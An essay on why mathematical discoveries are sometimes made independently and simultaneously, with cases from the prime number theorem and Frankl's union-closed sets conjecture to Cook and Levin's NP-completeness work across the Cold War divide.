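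Pre-emption can hide short delays. If *h* is 2 a year but news of a proof spreads within a day, only about 0.5 per cent of theorems will have a duplicate, although without the first proof each would have arrived six months later on average. A low rate of duplication is therefore weak evidence for long delays unless we also know how quickly news spreads.

Some rivals give up before anyone has published. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put their chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, nine times the real figure. If mathematicians are equally pessimistic, they may avoid a problem because a strong competitor is working on it. Without that competitor, more of them would have tried, and the delay would have been shorter than the formula suggests.

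Mathematicians can also lose interest in a subject. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying now that AI can solve them. The total rate at which those problems are solved has presumably still risen. Mathematicians also left the theory of foliations in the 1970s, but nothing comparable to AI replaced them. A foliation fills a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Thurston had quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, and within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying it.

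Thurston didn't think the subject had run out of approachable questions. He believed that neighbouring fields would have advanced much faster if people had stayed, and *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field had called for further work. When people abandon a question, 1/*h* can greatly underestimate the delay. If 1/*h* is 33 years but everyone leaves the field after five, the chance that someone finds the answer before then is only 14 per cent. Otherwise the question stays open until people come back. Some forty years after Thurston's paper, Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas about foliations and showed that a 1965 theorem about three-dimensional spaces has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

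## Old conjectures after a new method: several proofs, or only one

When a new method brings an old conjecture within reach, everyone who knows both can start work immediately, so several people may prove it at about the same time. Whitty suggests this as one cause of simultaneous proofs and calls the result that prompts them an "unlocking idea".

On this account, the mathematicians need only read the same paper and don't have to be in touch with each other. Simultaneous proofs should also appear soon after a new method, however old the conjecture is. Some famous pairs of proofs fit this account well and others badly, and a few old conjectures received only one proof even after a suitable method appeared.

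### The prime number theorem

The number of primes below *x* is approximately *x*/ln *x*. For a million, the formula gives 72,382, while the true number is 78,498. The ratio between the two approaches 1 as *x* grows. Mathematicians conjectured this in the eighteenth century, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann published a nine-page paper with what amounted to a plan for proving it.

The plan relied on the zeta function, which is the sum

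ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann allowed *s* to be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. He found a formula for the number of primes up to *x* in terms of the function's zeros, the values of *s* at which it equals 0. Each zero adds a fluctuation to the count. Ignoring logarithms, a zero with real part *r* produces a fluctuation of about the size of *x*^*r*, while the main part of the count is about the size of *x*. A zero with real part 1 would produce a fluctuation as large as the count itself.

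Euler's product rules out zeros with a real part greater than 1. The missing step was to rule them out where the real part is exactly 1. *Charles-Joseph de la Vallée Poussin* (1964), an obituary, gives this as the first step of de la Vallée Poussin's proof. Hadamard's *Sur la distribution des zéros de la fonction ζ(s)*, from the same year as that proof, also derives the facts about primes from facts about the zeros.

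Garrett (2015), in *Simple Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, calls the step "highly non-trivial", though the argument that has since become standard takes only a few lines. It starts from the expression 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ, which equals 2(1 + cos θ)² and so is never negative. Together with Euler's product, this implies that

|ζ(σ)³ × ζ(σ + *it*)⁴ × ζ(σ + 2*it*)| ≥ 1

for every σ greater than 1. As σ approaches 1, the first factor grows like 1/(σ − 1)³. If the function had a zero at 1 + *it*, the second factor would shrink at least as fast as (σ − 1)⁴. The third factor stays bounded, so the whole product would shrink to 0, which contradicts the inequality.

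Nobody supplied this step for 37 years, and then two people did in the same year. Derbyshire (2003), in *Prime Obsession*, quotes the mathematician Harold Edwards as saying that there was almost no progress for 30 years, and then in less than ten Hadamard, de la Vallée Poussin and Hans von Mangoldt proved the theorem, Riemann's main formula and several related results. Edwards thought it was as if mathematicians had needed that long to digest Riemann's ideas. MacTutor's *Jacques Salomon Hadamard* gives a simpler explanation, that the necessary tools did not exist in Riemann's time.

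The dates support the simpler reason. In 1893 Hadamard published a study of a class of functions closely related to zeta, and the proofs that followed drew on it. Perhaps that paper, more than Riemann's, made the proofs possible, in which case they followed after three years rather than 37. Hadamard was also harder to replace than the coincidence of 1896 suggests, because without him the other prover would have lacked one of the tools.

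In 1948 Atle Selberg found a new formula about primes, and he and Paul Erdős used it to prove the theorem again, this time without complex numbers. Whitty calls this an "infamous affair", because the two fell out over the credit. Erdős had started from Selberg's formula, so their proofs were simultaneous but hardly independent.

### The union-closed sets conjecture

A collection of sets is union-closed if the union of any two of its sets is also in the collection. In 1979 Peter Frankl conjectured that in every finite union-closed collection with at least one non-empty set, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. No larger fraction would work, because in the collection consisting of the empty set and {1}, the only element, 1, belongs to exactly half of the sets.

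Mathematicians published more than 50 papers on special cases and reformulations, and an open online collaboration called Polymath11 also worked on the problem. But nobody could prove that some element always belongs to a fixed fraction of the sets, even one in a million. The best general bound shrank towards zero as the collection grew. On 17 November 2022, Gilmer, a machine-learning researcher at Google, proved in *A constant lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2022) that the fraction is at least 1 per cent. The proof used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

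If someone picks one of *N* sets at random, with equal chances, the entropy of the choice is log₂ *N* bits, the most that any way of picking from them can give. In a union-closed collection, the union of two sets picked independently in this way is also one of the *N* sets, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ *N*. But Gilmer proved that if no element belongs to more than 1 per cent of the sets, taking the union raises the entropy by at least 26 per cent. Such a collection therefore can't be union-closed.

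Cambie (2023), in *Progress on the union-closed conjecture and offsprings in winter 2022-2023*, illustrates the entropy method with the collection {1}, {2}. A random choice from this collection has an entropy of 1 bit. The union of two independent choices is {1} a quarter of the time, {2} a quarter of the time and {1, 2} half the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Because the entropy rises, the collection is not union-closed. Cambie also shows that the method fails for the seven subsets of {1, 2, 3} that have at most two elements. Each element belongs to three of the seven, which is less than half, and the collection isn't union-closed. But the entropy falls from 2.81 to 2.70 bits, so the method doesn't detect that the collection isn't union-closed.

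Gilmer wrote that a sharp version of one lemma would give a bound of 38.2 per cent, and that reaching 50 per cent would take additional ideas. The 38.2 per cent comes from comparing the entropy of a random set with that of the union of two such sets. If each element is in a random set with probability *p*, independently of the others, it is in the union with probability 2*p* − *p*². A yes-or-no event has the same entropy whether its probability is *q* or 1 − *q*, so the two entropies are equal when 2*p* − *p*² = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2 per cent. Taking the union raises the entropy when *p* is below this value and lowers it when *p* is above.

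Four groups proved the 38.2 per cent bound within a week. Three of their papers appeared on the same day, and the fourth followed almost immediately. According to Cambie, all four groups reduced the problem to essentially the same inequality in one variable:

*h*(*x*²) ≥ φ × *x* × *h*(*x*) for every *x* from 0 to 1.

Here *h*(*x*) is the entropy of an event with probability *x*, and φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618.

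They reached the inequality in different ways. Alweiss, Huang and Sellke (2022), in *Improved Lower Bound for Frankl's Union-Closed Sets Conjecture*, showed that in the worst case the relevant probabilities take at most two values, and checked the inequality by computer. Sawin (2022), in *An improved lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture*, used the calculus of variations, but the first version of the paper contained an error in the proof of a similar inequality. Chase and Lovett (2022), in *Approximate union closed conjecture*, dated 22 November, proved a two-variable version and relied on Alweiss and colleagues for the one-variable version. A day later Pebody (2022), in *Extension of a method of Gilmer*, merged the probabilities two at a time until only one non-zero value remained, but left two lemmas marked "To be proven".

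The inequality turned out to be old. Alweiss and colleagues noticed that Ravi Boppana had mentioned it in a 1985 paper about logical formulas. After the four papers appeared, Boppana published a short proof, which Cambie traces to 1989. The four groups were therefore both working on the same step simultaneously and rediscovering it.

Whether this was a fourfold discovery depends on how strictly one counts. Alweiss and colleagues describe the other three papers as concurrent and independent of their own. Of the three papers that appeared together, Sawin considered only the proof by Alweiss and colleagues completely independent, because Chase and Lovett had borrowed a lemma and Sawin's own first version had an error. The two teams had also shown each other their drafts, so they may have agreed on when to publish. Either way, if any one of the groups had been busy with something else, the bound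 would still have arrived within days, or at most weeks.

Other parts of their papers were harder to replace. Chase and Lovett extended the bound to collections in which nearly all combinations stay inside the collection, and proved that 38.2 per cent is the best possible figure for such collections. Sawin sketched a way to get slightly past 38.2 per cent for the original problem by choosing two sets that are not independent of each other.

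In December 2022, Yu (2022), in *Dimension-Free Bounds for the Union-Closed Sets Conjecture*, and Cambie (2022), in *Better bounds for the union-closed sets conjecture using the entropy approach*, worked out that sketch in parallel and raised the bound to about 38.23 per cent. Gilmer's preprint had also included a stronger conjecture that would have implied Frankl's. Sawin disproved it, and Ellis (2022), in *Note*, independently did the same a day later. By the end of the year, mathematicians had duplicated three separate steps prompted by Gilmer's preprint.

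No one is known to have duplicated Gilmer's preprint. Entropy had been in the textbooks for decades, and dozens of capable people had worked on the conjecture, but none of them published anything like its argument in 43 years. A later preprint claiming to prove the full conjecture had a serious flaw, which Terence Tao pointed out to its author. *Entropy methods in combinatorics*, a survey from July 2026, still lists the conjecture as open. In October 2026 Costa and Sadhu raised the bound to 38.29 per cent in *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture*. The bound had gone from nothing to 38.2 per cent in under a week, but it rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the next nearly four years.

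### Cap sets and prime gaps

The cap set problem followed a similar course in May 2016. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, in a space where each coordinate has three possible values. The cards in the game Set form such a space with four dimensions, since each card has four features and each feature comes in three forms. Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach published a polynomial method for a closely related problem with four values per coordinate. Before the end of the month, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had each adapted it to cap sets. They proved that a cap set in *n* dimensions has at most roughly 2.756^*n* of the 3^*n* points, and published the result together.

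A new method solves only the problems it fits. A sunflower is a group of *k* sets in which every pair has the same elements in common. In the 1970s Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that any sunflower-free collection of subsets of an *n*-element set is exponentially smaller than the collection of all 2^*n* subsets. Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Christopher Umans showed that the cap set bound implies the case *k* = 3. The other cases stayed open for ten years after that bound was proved, until Bucić, He and Lee (2026) proved them all in *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture*.

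The wait was longer for prime gaps, where the question was whether infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. In 2005, after a stalemate of almost twenty years, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım found a method that came very close to an answer. In the spring of 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within 70 million of each other. That November, James Maynard reduced the distance to 600 with a different refinement of the 2005 method, and Tao found essentially the same refinement at about the same time.

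Whitty gives Zhang and Maynard as an example of mathematicians making independent advances after a new idea made them possible. Maynard and Tao are a clearer example of independence, since Zhang's theorem was already famous when Maynard finished. But Maynard's proof did not use Zhang's, so without Zhang, mathematicians would probably have waited only about half a year longer to learn that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a bounded distance of each other.

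### Simultaneous proofs without a new method

Van der Waerden's conjecture of 1926, a less convenient example, concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Van der Waerden conjectured that, among tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1, the permanent is smallest when all the entries are equal. For a table with *n* rows, this minimum is *n*!/*n*^*n*. The case *n* = 2 is easy. If the top row is *a* and 1 − *a*, the permanent is *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is smallest at *a* = ½, where it equals ½.

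Egorychev and Falikman both used the Alexandrov–Fenchel inequality, a theorem about the volumes of combined shapes, to prove the general case. Whitty points out that the inequality was also a multiple discovery. He treats Marcus and Newman's weaker result as the key idea, but both that result and the inequality were decades old by then. They can explain why a proof was possible, but not why two people found one at nearly the same time.

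In 2011 an anonymous commenter on *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* mentioned rumours that the two proofs were not independent, but gave no evidence. An unsourced rumour is a poor reason to remove the case from the list, though anyone who wants only well-documented cases might leave it out.

In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi settled an old question about computers with very little memory. If such a machine can make guesses, it can easily confirm that a route exists between two points in a network by guessing the route one step at a time. The question was whether it could also confirm that no route exists. Immerman and Szelepcsényi both found that it can, by counting the points that can be reached from the start. If the machine has established that there are exactly 50, it can find routes to 50 points other than the target and conclude that the target can't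 be reached. It can work out the number 50 in a similar way, using the number of points within one step to find the number within two steps, and so on.

This argument needs almost no earlier theory, and no particular result seems to have prompted it. Lipton and Regan date the question to 1965, when Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the paper that founded the field. Regan accepted a reader's suggestion that interest in these machines had grown in the 1980s. If so, the discovery rate may have risen mainly because more people were thinking about them. The timing may also have been luck.

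### Conjectures with only one proof

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat asserted that *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Few problems have attracted as many attempts. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet connected this isolated puzzle to a central part of number theory by proving that Fermat's assertion would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. Andrew Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to settle Fermat's problem. He completed the proof in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, when nobody else had one.

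The Poincaré conjecture, posed in 1904, states that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge is a sphere, up to stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a way of smoothing out the curvature of a space, much as heat evens out in a piece of metal, but the space can pinch and tear as it smooths. In preprints from 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman showed how to control this, and again nobody else had a proof.

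Both conjectures were as precise as any mathematician could wish, and both became more approachable after a new method. They therefore look like exceptions to the unlocking account. The dates alone do not explain the difference:

| Problem | Unlocking result | Proof | Wait | Groups with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | 1982 | 2002–03 | 20 years | 1 |
| Permanent conjecture | about 1960 | about 1980 | 20 years | 2 |
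| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1986 | 1994 | 8 years | 1 |
| Bounded prime gaps | 2005 | 2013 | 8 years | 3, by two methods |
| Prime number theorem | 1893 | 1896 | 3 years | 2 |
| Cap set bound | May 2016 | May 2016 | under a month | 2 |
| Union-closed, 38.2% | November 2022 | November 2022 | under a week | up to 4 |

The shortest waits all ended in several proofs, as one would expect if the rate was very high. Among the longer waits, those that ended in one proof look much like those that ended in several. All these cases are famous, many of them because of the coincidence, so the table can't show how common simultaneous proofs are.

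Perelman's lack of a rival is consistent with Gowers's point that Hamilton's work made a second proof more likely. Suppose other people would have found proofs at an average rate of one a century without that work and one every 20 years with it. Hamilton's work would then have made a second proof within a year of the first about five times as likely, but the probability would still have been slightly below 5 per cent.

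### Heavy machinery

Whitty has a more specific explanation for missing duplicates. Some methods, which Whitty calls "big machinery", are so large that few people can use them. The usual example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof fills thousands of pages by many authors. Once mathematicians could apply it, through the theorem of O'Nan and Scott, a number of old conjectures became what Peter Cameron called "low-hanging fruit". Whitty argues that at first only a small circle could prove these conjectures, and that its members knew each other well enough to divide the work.

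Whitty's best example comes from graph theory. It concerns networks drawn on paper without crossings, in which exactly three lines meet at every point. In 1977 Stanley Fiorini and Robin Wilson conjectured that such a network contains a triangle if it has at least four points and there is essentially only one way to colour its lines with three colours so that lines of the same colour never meet. Steve Fisk made the same conjecture at the same time, which Whitty finds unsurprising, since many people were then studying graph colouring.

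Only Tom Fowler is known to have proved the conjecture. He did so in 1998 as a doctoral student of Robin Thomas, a leading expert on a method of taking networks apart that grew out of the work of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour. Fowler's proof is long and difficult, depends partly on a computer, and exists in full only in his dissertation. Very few people could have proved the conjecture this way, though anyone curious about colouring could have made it. Whitty thinks that the chance of a simultaneous proof in 1998 "must have been very remote", and that nobody is likely to look for a proof by other means.

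The argument is plausible, but one of Whitty's other examples counts against it. Moufang loops are systems of multiplication that obey only a weakened form of the associative law, so the placing of brackets can matter. Around 2003, at least three groups independently proved that the size of any Moufang loop is a multiple of the size of every smaller loop inside it. All three proofs depended on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987, which is heavy machinery by most standards.

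The difference may be that a mathematician can cite Kleidman's theorem without knowing how to prove it, whereas Fowler had to use the machinery itself, which takes years of training. By the same reasoning, the Alexandrov–Fenchel inequality was easy to use, regardless of how hard it was to prove. Gilmer's method was easier still, since it needed only two standard facts about entropy. Cameron also made the new group theory easier to use with an introductory survey, published within two years of O'Nan and Scott's theorem. Whitty's deterrent should therefore weaken once someone turns a method into a theorem that others can cite.

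Wiles and Perelman both had to work with technical machinery, not just quote a theorem. Ribet's theorem was easy to quote, but it only moved the difficulty to the conjecture about elliptic curves, which most number theorists considered out of reach. The later work on that conjecture fits Whitty's picture of a small, coordinated circle. Wiles and Taylor had proved only part of it. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor were among the few people who could have competed to prove the rest, and they proved it together around 1999.

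Whitty expected teamwork to make duplicates rarer for the same reason. In Polymath8, an online collaboration, many mathematicians improved the bounds on prime gaps. Whitty doubted that one person working alone could have done as well, much less two at once. Whitty predicted that computerised proof would also make duplicates rarer, because it would favour large teams. The AI-assisted races of 2026 tested that prediction.

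The amount of work left after the unlocking result matters at least as much as the effort of learning that result. After Gilmer's preprint, proving the 38.2 per cent bound required one sharper lemma, whereas proving the Poincaré conjecture after Hamilton's paper required a theory of how spaces pinch. Inferring the amount of work left only from how long it took would be circular, but Gilmer judged it in advance. He described the 38.2 per cent bound as a matter of sharpening a lemma and said the full union-closed sets conjecture needed additional ideas. Four groups proved the bound within a week, and nobody has proved the full conjecture.

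### Secrecy and pre-emption

Wiles worked on Fermat's problem for about seven years and told almost nobody. His secrecy may not explain why there was no second proof, because secrecy affects rivals in two opposite ways. It slows them down, since they can't build on partial results they haven't seen, but it also keeps them from being scared off by a competitor. Between 1986 and 1993, any number theorist who wanted to attack the conjecture about elliptic curves had no reason to think that Wiles was ahead.

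The lack of a rival in those years is therefore better evidence than usual that other people would have found proofs at a low rate, although seven years is a short test. If they would have found one every two years on average, the chance of none in seven years would be only 3 per cent, and if one every ten years, 50 per cent. The record makes an average delay of a year or two unlikely but is compatible with one of ten years.

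Wiles also accidentally created something like an experiment in whether other experts could complete a proof once they knew its general strategy. After the announcement in June 1993, a gap emerged in the argument, and it took until September 1994 to repair it. For much of that time other experts knew the strategy and knew that it was incomplete, but none of them completed it first. The experiment was imperfect because Wiles did not release the manuscript, so outsiders could not see exactly what was missing, and many presumably expected him to fix it.

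Pre-emption may well explain why nobody produced a different proof of the Poincaré conjecture soon after Perelman's first preprint in November 2002, though it can't explain why nobody had proved the conjecture earlier. Perelman's preprints were terse, and several teams spent the next few years writing out the details. The people on these teams were among the best placed to find a proof of their own, but they had little reason to look for one while there was a probably correct proof to check.

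In the union-closed case, news spread too slowly to stop other groups from publishing. Pebody's note cites only Gilmer, although three other papers with the same bound had just appeared. It also has two unproved lemmas, which suggests that it was written in a hurry. If one of the other groups had finished three days sooner, Pebody might well have left the note unpublished, and Chase and Lovett might have published only their extension. Historians would then have had only one paper to count, even though the other groups would have been just as close to a proof.

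## Mathematicians cut off from each other: Cook, Levin and the Cold War

Mathematicians usually stop looking for a proof once someone publishes one, so nobody learns how long the next person would have taken. This problem largely disappears when two groups of mathematicians can't read each other's work, because a result published in one group doesn't end the search in the other. Nobody has run a real experiment on rediscovery, but this kind of separation comes close, since historians can check whether both groups found the same result once contact resumes.

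The Soviet Union is the longest example. Borjas and Doran (2012) report in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that from 1922 to 1992 the Soviet government controlled, to varying degrees, which scientists could write to Western colleagues, where scientists could travel and publish, and what they could read. In 1936 a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost exclusively at home and in Russian.

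Soviet and Western mathematicians were never completely cut off from each other. American organisations began translating Soviet journals in 1949, and both sides had inherited the same mathematics from before the revolution. This shared knowledge may have been enough to lead people in Moscow and Toronto to the same theorem, but a community without it might never have found the theorem.

### Turning a computation into a formula

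The best-documented Cold War duplicate concerns problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Consider the formula

(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*).

Each letter can be true or false, and the satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Making *x* and *z* true and *y* false works here. The obvious way to find such a choice is to try all eight combinations. With 100 letters there are about 10³⁰ combinations, though checking any one is still quick.

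Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the problems that a fast method can solve. The class NP contains the problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, including satisfiability. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, showed that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The proof turns the run of a machine into a formula. For any problem in NP, there is a machine that guesses a solution and checks it within *T* steps. The machine works on a tape divided into squares and can't get beyond square *T* in *T* steps, so the whole run fits into a table with a row for each step and a column for each square.

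Cook describes the table with statements that can be true or false. Some give the symbol in a particular square at a particular step, and others give the machine's state or the square it is reading. The formula then lists the conditions for a proper run: the machine reads exactly one square at each step, the first row contains the input, each row follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and the machine accepts at some point. Suppose the rules send the machine from state 2 to state 5 when it reads a 1. For every square and step, the formula includes the condition "not in state 2, or not reading this square, or no 1 in this square, or in state 5 at the next step".

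Any choice of true and false that satisfies the formula describes a run in which the machine accepts, and such a run exists only if the original problem has a solution. The formula is long but manageable, with about four million statements for a machine with 3 symbols, 10 states and a limit of 1,000 steps. Computer scientists now use "NP-complete" for any problem in NP that, like satisfiability, is as hard as any other in the class.

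### Levin's two pages

In Moscow, Levin reached the same conclusion in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). The journal received the two-page paper on 7 June 1972. The paper lists six "universal" problems, Levin's word for NP-complete ones, and according to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) it contains "not a single proof".

The task in the sixth problem is to fill in a table, given the numbers around its border and a rule for which numbers may stand next to each other. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the work began with this problem, now called Tiling, because such a table can directly represent the run of a machine. Cook appears to have used the same idea of a table with conditions on neighbouring entries.

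Cook and Levin used different definitions of what it means for problem A to be no harder than problem B. Cook allowed a fast program for A to look up the answers to as many cases of B as it had time for. Levin's definition was stricter, requiring a single translation of each case of A into a case of B, together with fast ways to translate the solutions in both directions. Cook also stated the theorem for tautologies, formulas that are true for all values of their variables. Under his definition, this is equivalent to stating it for satisfiable formulas, since a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation can't be satisfied. Their lists of problems overlap in two places, one about logical formulas and the other about finding a copy of one network inside another.

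In a second theorem, which has no counterpart in Cook's paper, Levin stated that every search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and a modest amount of extra time. The algorithm runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they produce, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. If a program of *l* bits would find and check a solution in *t* steps, this search takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps. The factor 2^*l* is about a million for a 20-bit program and enormous for programs of realistic length, but it doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

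Levin published the theorem without describing the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, reports that colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned what the algorithm was, so one of them, Sazonov, published another one in 1980.

### What each of them could have known

Boris Trakhtenbrot, a founder of Soviet complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory computations need), wrote his account partly because people in the West were unsure what Levin had done and when. Levin presented the results at seminars in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971, the year of Cook's paper, and in Novosibirsk in April 1972. Cook's paper had appeared in the proceedings of a new American conference, and Trakhtenbrot says it reached the Soviet Union no earlier than 1973. In March of that year, the audience at a conference for Kolmogorov's seventieth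 birthday still hadn't heard of it.

The two bibliographies are unusually good evidence that Cook and Levin made their discoveries independently. Cook cites eight works, none of them Soviet, and Levin cites four, all of them Soviet.

They still had a good deal in common. Both used the theory of computability from the 1930s, and Claude Shannon's work on switching circuits had started people on both sides thinking about how much work a computation needs. Trakhtenbrot quotes Hartmanis on Shannon's influence in America and says that the same was happening in the Soviet Union. In the 1960s Trakhtenbrot's group in Novosibirsk worked on the same problems as their Western colleagues and developed almost the same techniques. Grigori Tseitin, a 19-year-old student in Leningrad, had proved in 1956 that functions with only two possible values can be arbitrarily hard to compute. He didn't publish this,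 and Michael Rabin's similar results of 1960 weren't available in the Soviet Union until 1963.

Others in the West might have found Cook's theorem. Whitty writes that Jack Edmonds, who was working about seventy miles from Cook, "would have or could have discovered the same result", and that the same might be true of Richard Karp, a recent colleague of Cook's. These are guesses, since neither is known to have had a proof. But Levin was already giving talks, so the theorem would probably not have been delayed by more than a year or two in either half of the world.

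### A posed problem or a new concept?

Soviet mathematicians had wondered since the 1950s whether brute-force search, *perebor* in Russian, is sometimes unavoidable, but they disagreed on what would count as an answer. In 1959 Sergei Yablonsky claimed to have proved that it is unavoidable for a problem about switching circuits. He had shown that any method of a certain type for constructing very complex functions ends up constructing every function. Trakhtenbrot objected that this theorem has nothing to do with speed, because a simple machine can print a sequence of functions with the same property at one bit per step. Kolmogorov also disputed Yablonsky's claim.

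Trakhtenbrot then tried two other ways to make the question precise, though neither was the P versus NP question. In a 1965 paper, he measured the memory a computation needs. In 1966, he made a conjecture about a machine that has to find an unknown value by asking whether each guess is right, without counting the work of answering. His student Michael Dekhtiar proved the conjecture in 1969.

By 1970, Soviet mathematicians had a question they cared about but had not stated it as a precise problem. Cook and Levin independently supplied the missing definition and proved a theorem that showed why it was useful. Their work is evidence that mathematicians can independently arrive at the same definitions, as well as the same solutions to problems already posed.

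It is not very strong evidence, because Cook and Levin were both adapting an existing theory to computation with limited time, which is much easier than inventing one. Logicians already knew that the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm. Cook remarks that tautologies play the same part when one limits the search. Levin started from Kolmogorov's use of a universal machine, which can imitate every other machine.

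Even so, people could miss it. For years the favourite Soviet example of a search problem was finding the smallest circuit for a given function. When Trakhtenbrot wrote in 1984, nobody had proved it NP-complete, and he conceded that sticking with it might look like a "false strategy". Levin spent years trying to add that problem and others to the list of NP-complete problems.

### What Karp added

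The Soviet discovery might easily have gone unpublished. In his 2021 talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that combinatorics was not popular in Russia and that he thought his reductions worth publishing only if they reached a problem mathematicians cared about. Kolmogorov disagreed and wanted the universal problems published, though he found the optimal search algorithm too abstract.

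According to *Hardness of Search Problems*, Kolmogorov agreed to support a paper on the algorithm if Levin included the universal problems as well. Levin was in political trouble and feared a ban on publishing, so he submitted several papers that spring.

In the United States, Karp showed in 1972 that many well-known problems in areas such as networks and scheduling were NP-complete. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* also credits him with simplifying the reductions and choosing the names still in use. Trakhtenbrot says that Cook's theorem caused a sensation only after Karp's work. Soviet specialists had recognised at once that Levin's result was important, but it had no comparable effect, and Levin thinks it would have stayed obscure without Cook and Karp.

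If Cook had not proved his theorem, Levin's work would have supplied it almost immediately, but it might not have led to the large body of research that followed, at least not for some years. That research required somebody who knew both the theorem and which practical problems were worth testing.

Dekhtiar's 1969 result had a similar history. It implied that P and NP differ if programs can consult a suitable oracle, an imaginary source of instant answers. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found this independently in the United States and published it in 1975. They also constructed an oracle that makes P and NP the same, and offered the two results together as evidence that the usual formal systems might be unable to settle whether P equals NP. The Soviet researchers did not see this use for the theorem. Trakhtenbrot writes that he had no reason to look for the second oracle, because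 he thought his version was already the real problem.

### Information, flows and sums of powers

Discoveries came in quicker succession in algorithmic information theory. Solomonoff published its central definition, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, in 1964, Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966. Solomonoff wanted to predict how data will continue by giving more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Kolmogorov wanted to define the information and randomness in a single object.

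Solomonoff and Kolmogorov both found that the definition hardly depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so changing the language lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter of 1,000 bits makes little difference to a string whose shortest program has a million. This follows fairly directly from Turing's universal machine, which may be why three people found the definition in about three years. But Levin built on Kolmogorov's version, so Soviet work on search might have suffered without it, even though the definition was already in print in America.

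Ford and Fulkerson in California and Kotzig in Czechoslovakia, on opposite sides of the Cold War divide, found the max-flow min-cut theorem within about two years of each other. The theorem concerns the tightest bottleneck in a network. Whitty finds the coincidence unsurprising, given what mathematicians and industry were working on. Shannon's group, also in the United States, wrote about the theorem in the same year as Kotzig, so the political divide had no visible effect on the timing.

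Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland, who both discovered the Bernoulli numbers, were much further apart. These numbers are the coefficients of *n* in the formulas for sums of powers. For example, the sum of the first *n* squares is *n*³/3 + *n*²/2 + *n*/6, which gives 1/6, and the sum of the first *n* fourth powers is *n*⁵/5 + *n*⁴/2 + *n*³/3 − *n*/30, which gives −1/30. The historians whom Whitty cites find this coincidence especially striking because the numbers are so specific and no general trend in mathematics led to them.

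I think the specificity makes it less surprising. The numbers are the only right answer to a question several cultures had asked, and anyone who works out enough of the formulas and looks for a pattern will find them. Whitty notes that they were already present in all but name in a formula Johann Faulhaber published in 1631. The case is good evidence that such a question can lead isolated people to the same answer. We can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because we would also need to know what Bernoulli's contemporaries in Japan didn't find.

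### What only one side found

Borjas and Doran provide a partial comparison of Soviet and American mathematics during the Cold War. They counted papers by field from 1984 to 1989, when American mathematicians published about three times as many papers as Soviet ones overall. For every American paper, there were 1.4 Soviet papers in integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics. The two largest Soviet fields dealt with differential equations, while the two largest American fields were statistics and operations research.

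Some of this had practical causes. Soviet mathematicians had less money for computers, and the probabilist Lawrence Shepp told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it involved sensitive data. But Borjas and Doran attribute most of it to history. Kolmogorov founded a school in Moscow that attracted Vladimir Arnold, and together they made several areas of analysis and mechanics much stronger there than in America. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds in the United States, producing a body of work that Borjas and Doran say was "never replicated in the Soviet Union".

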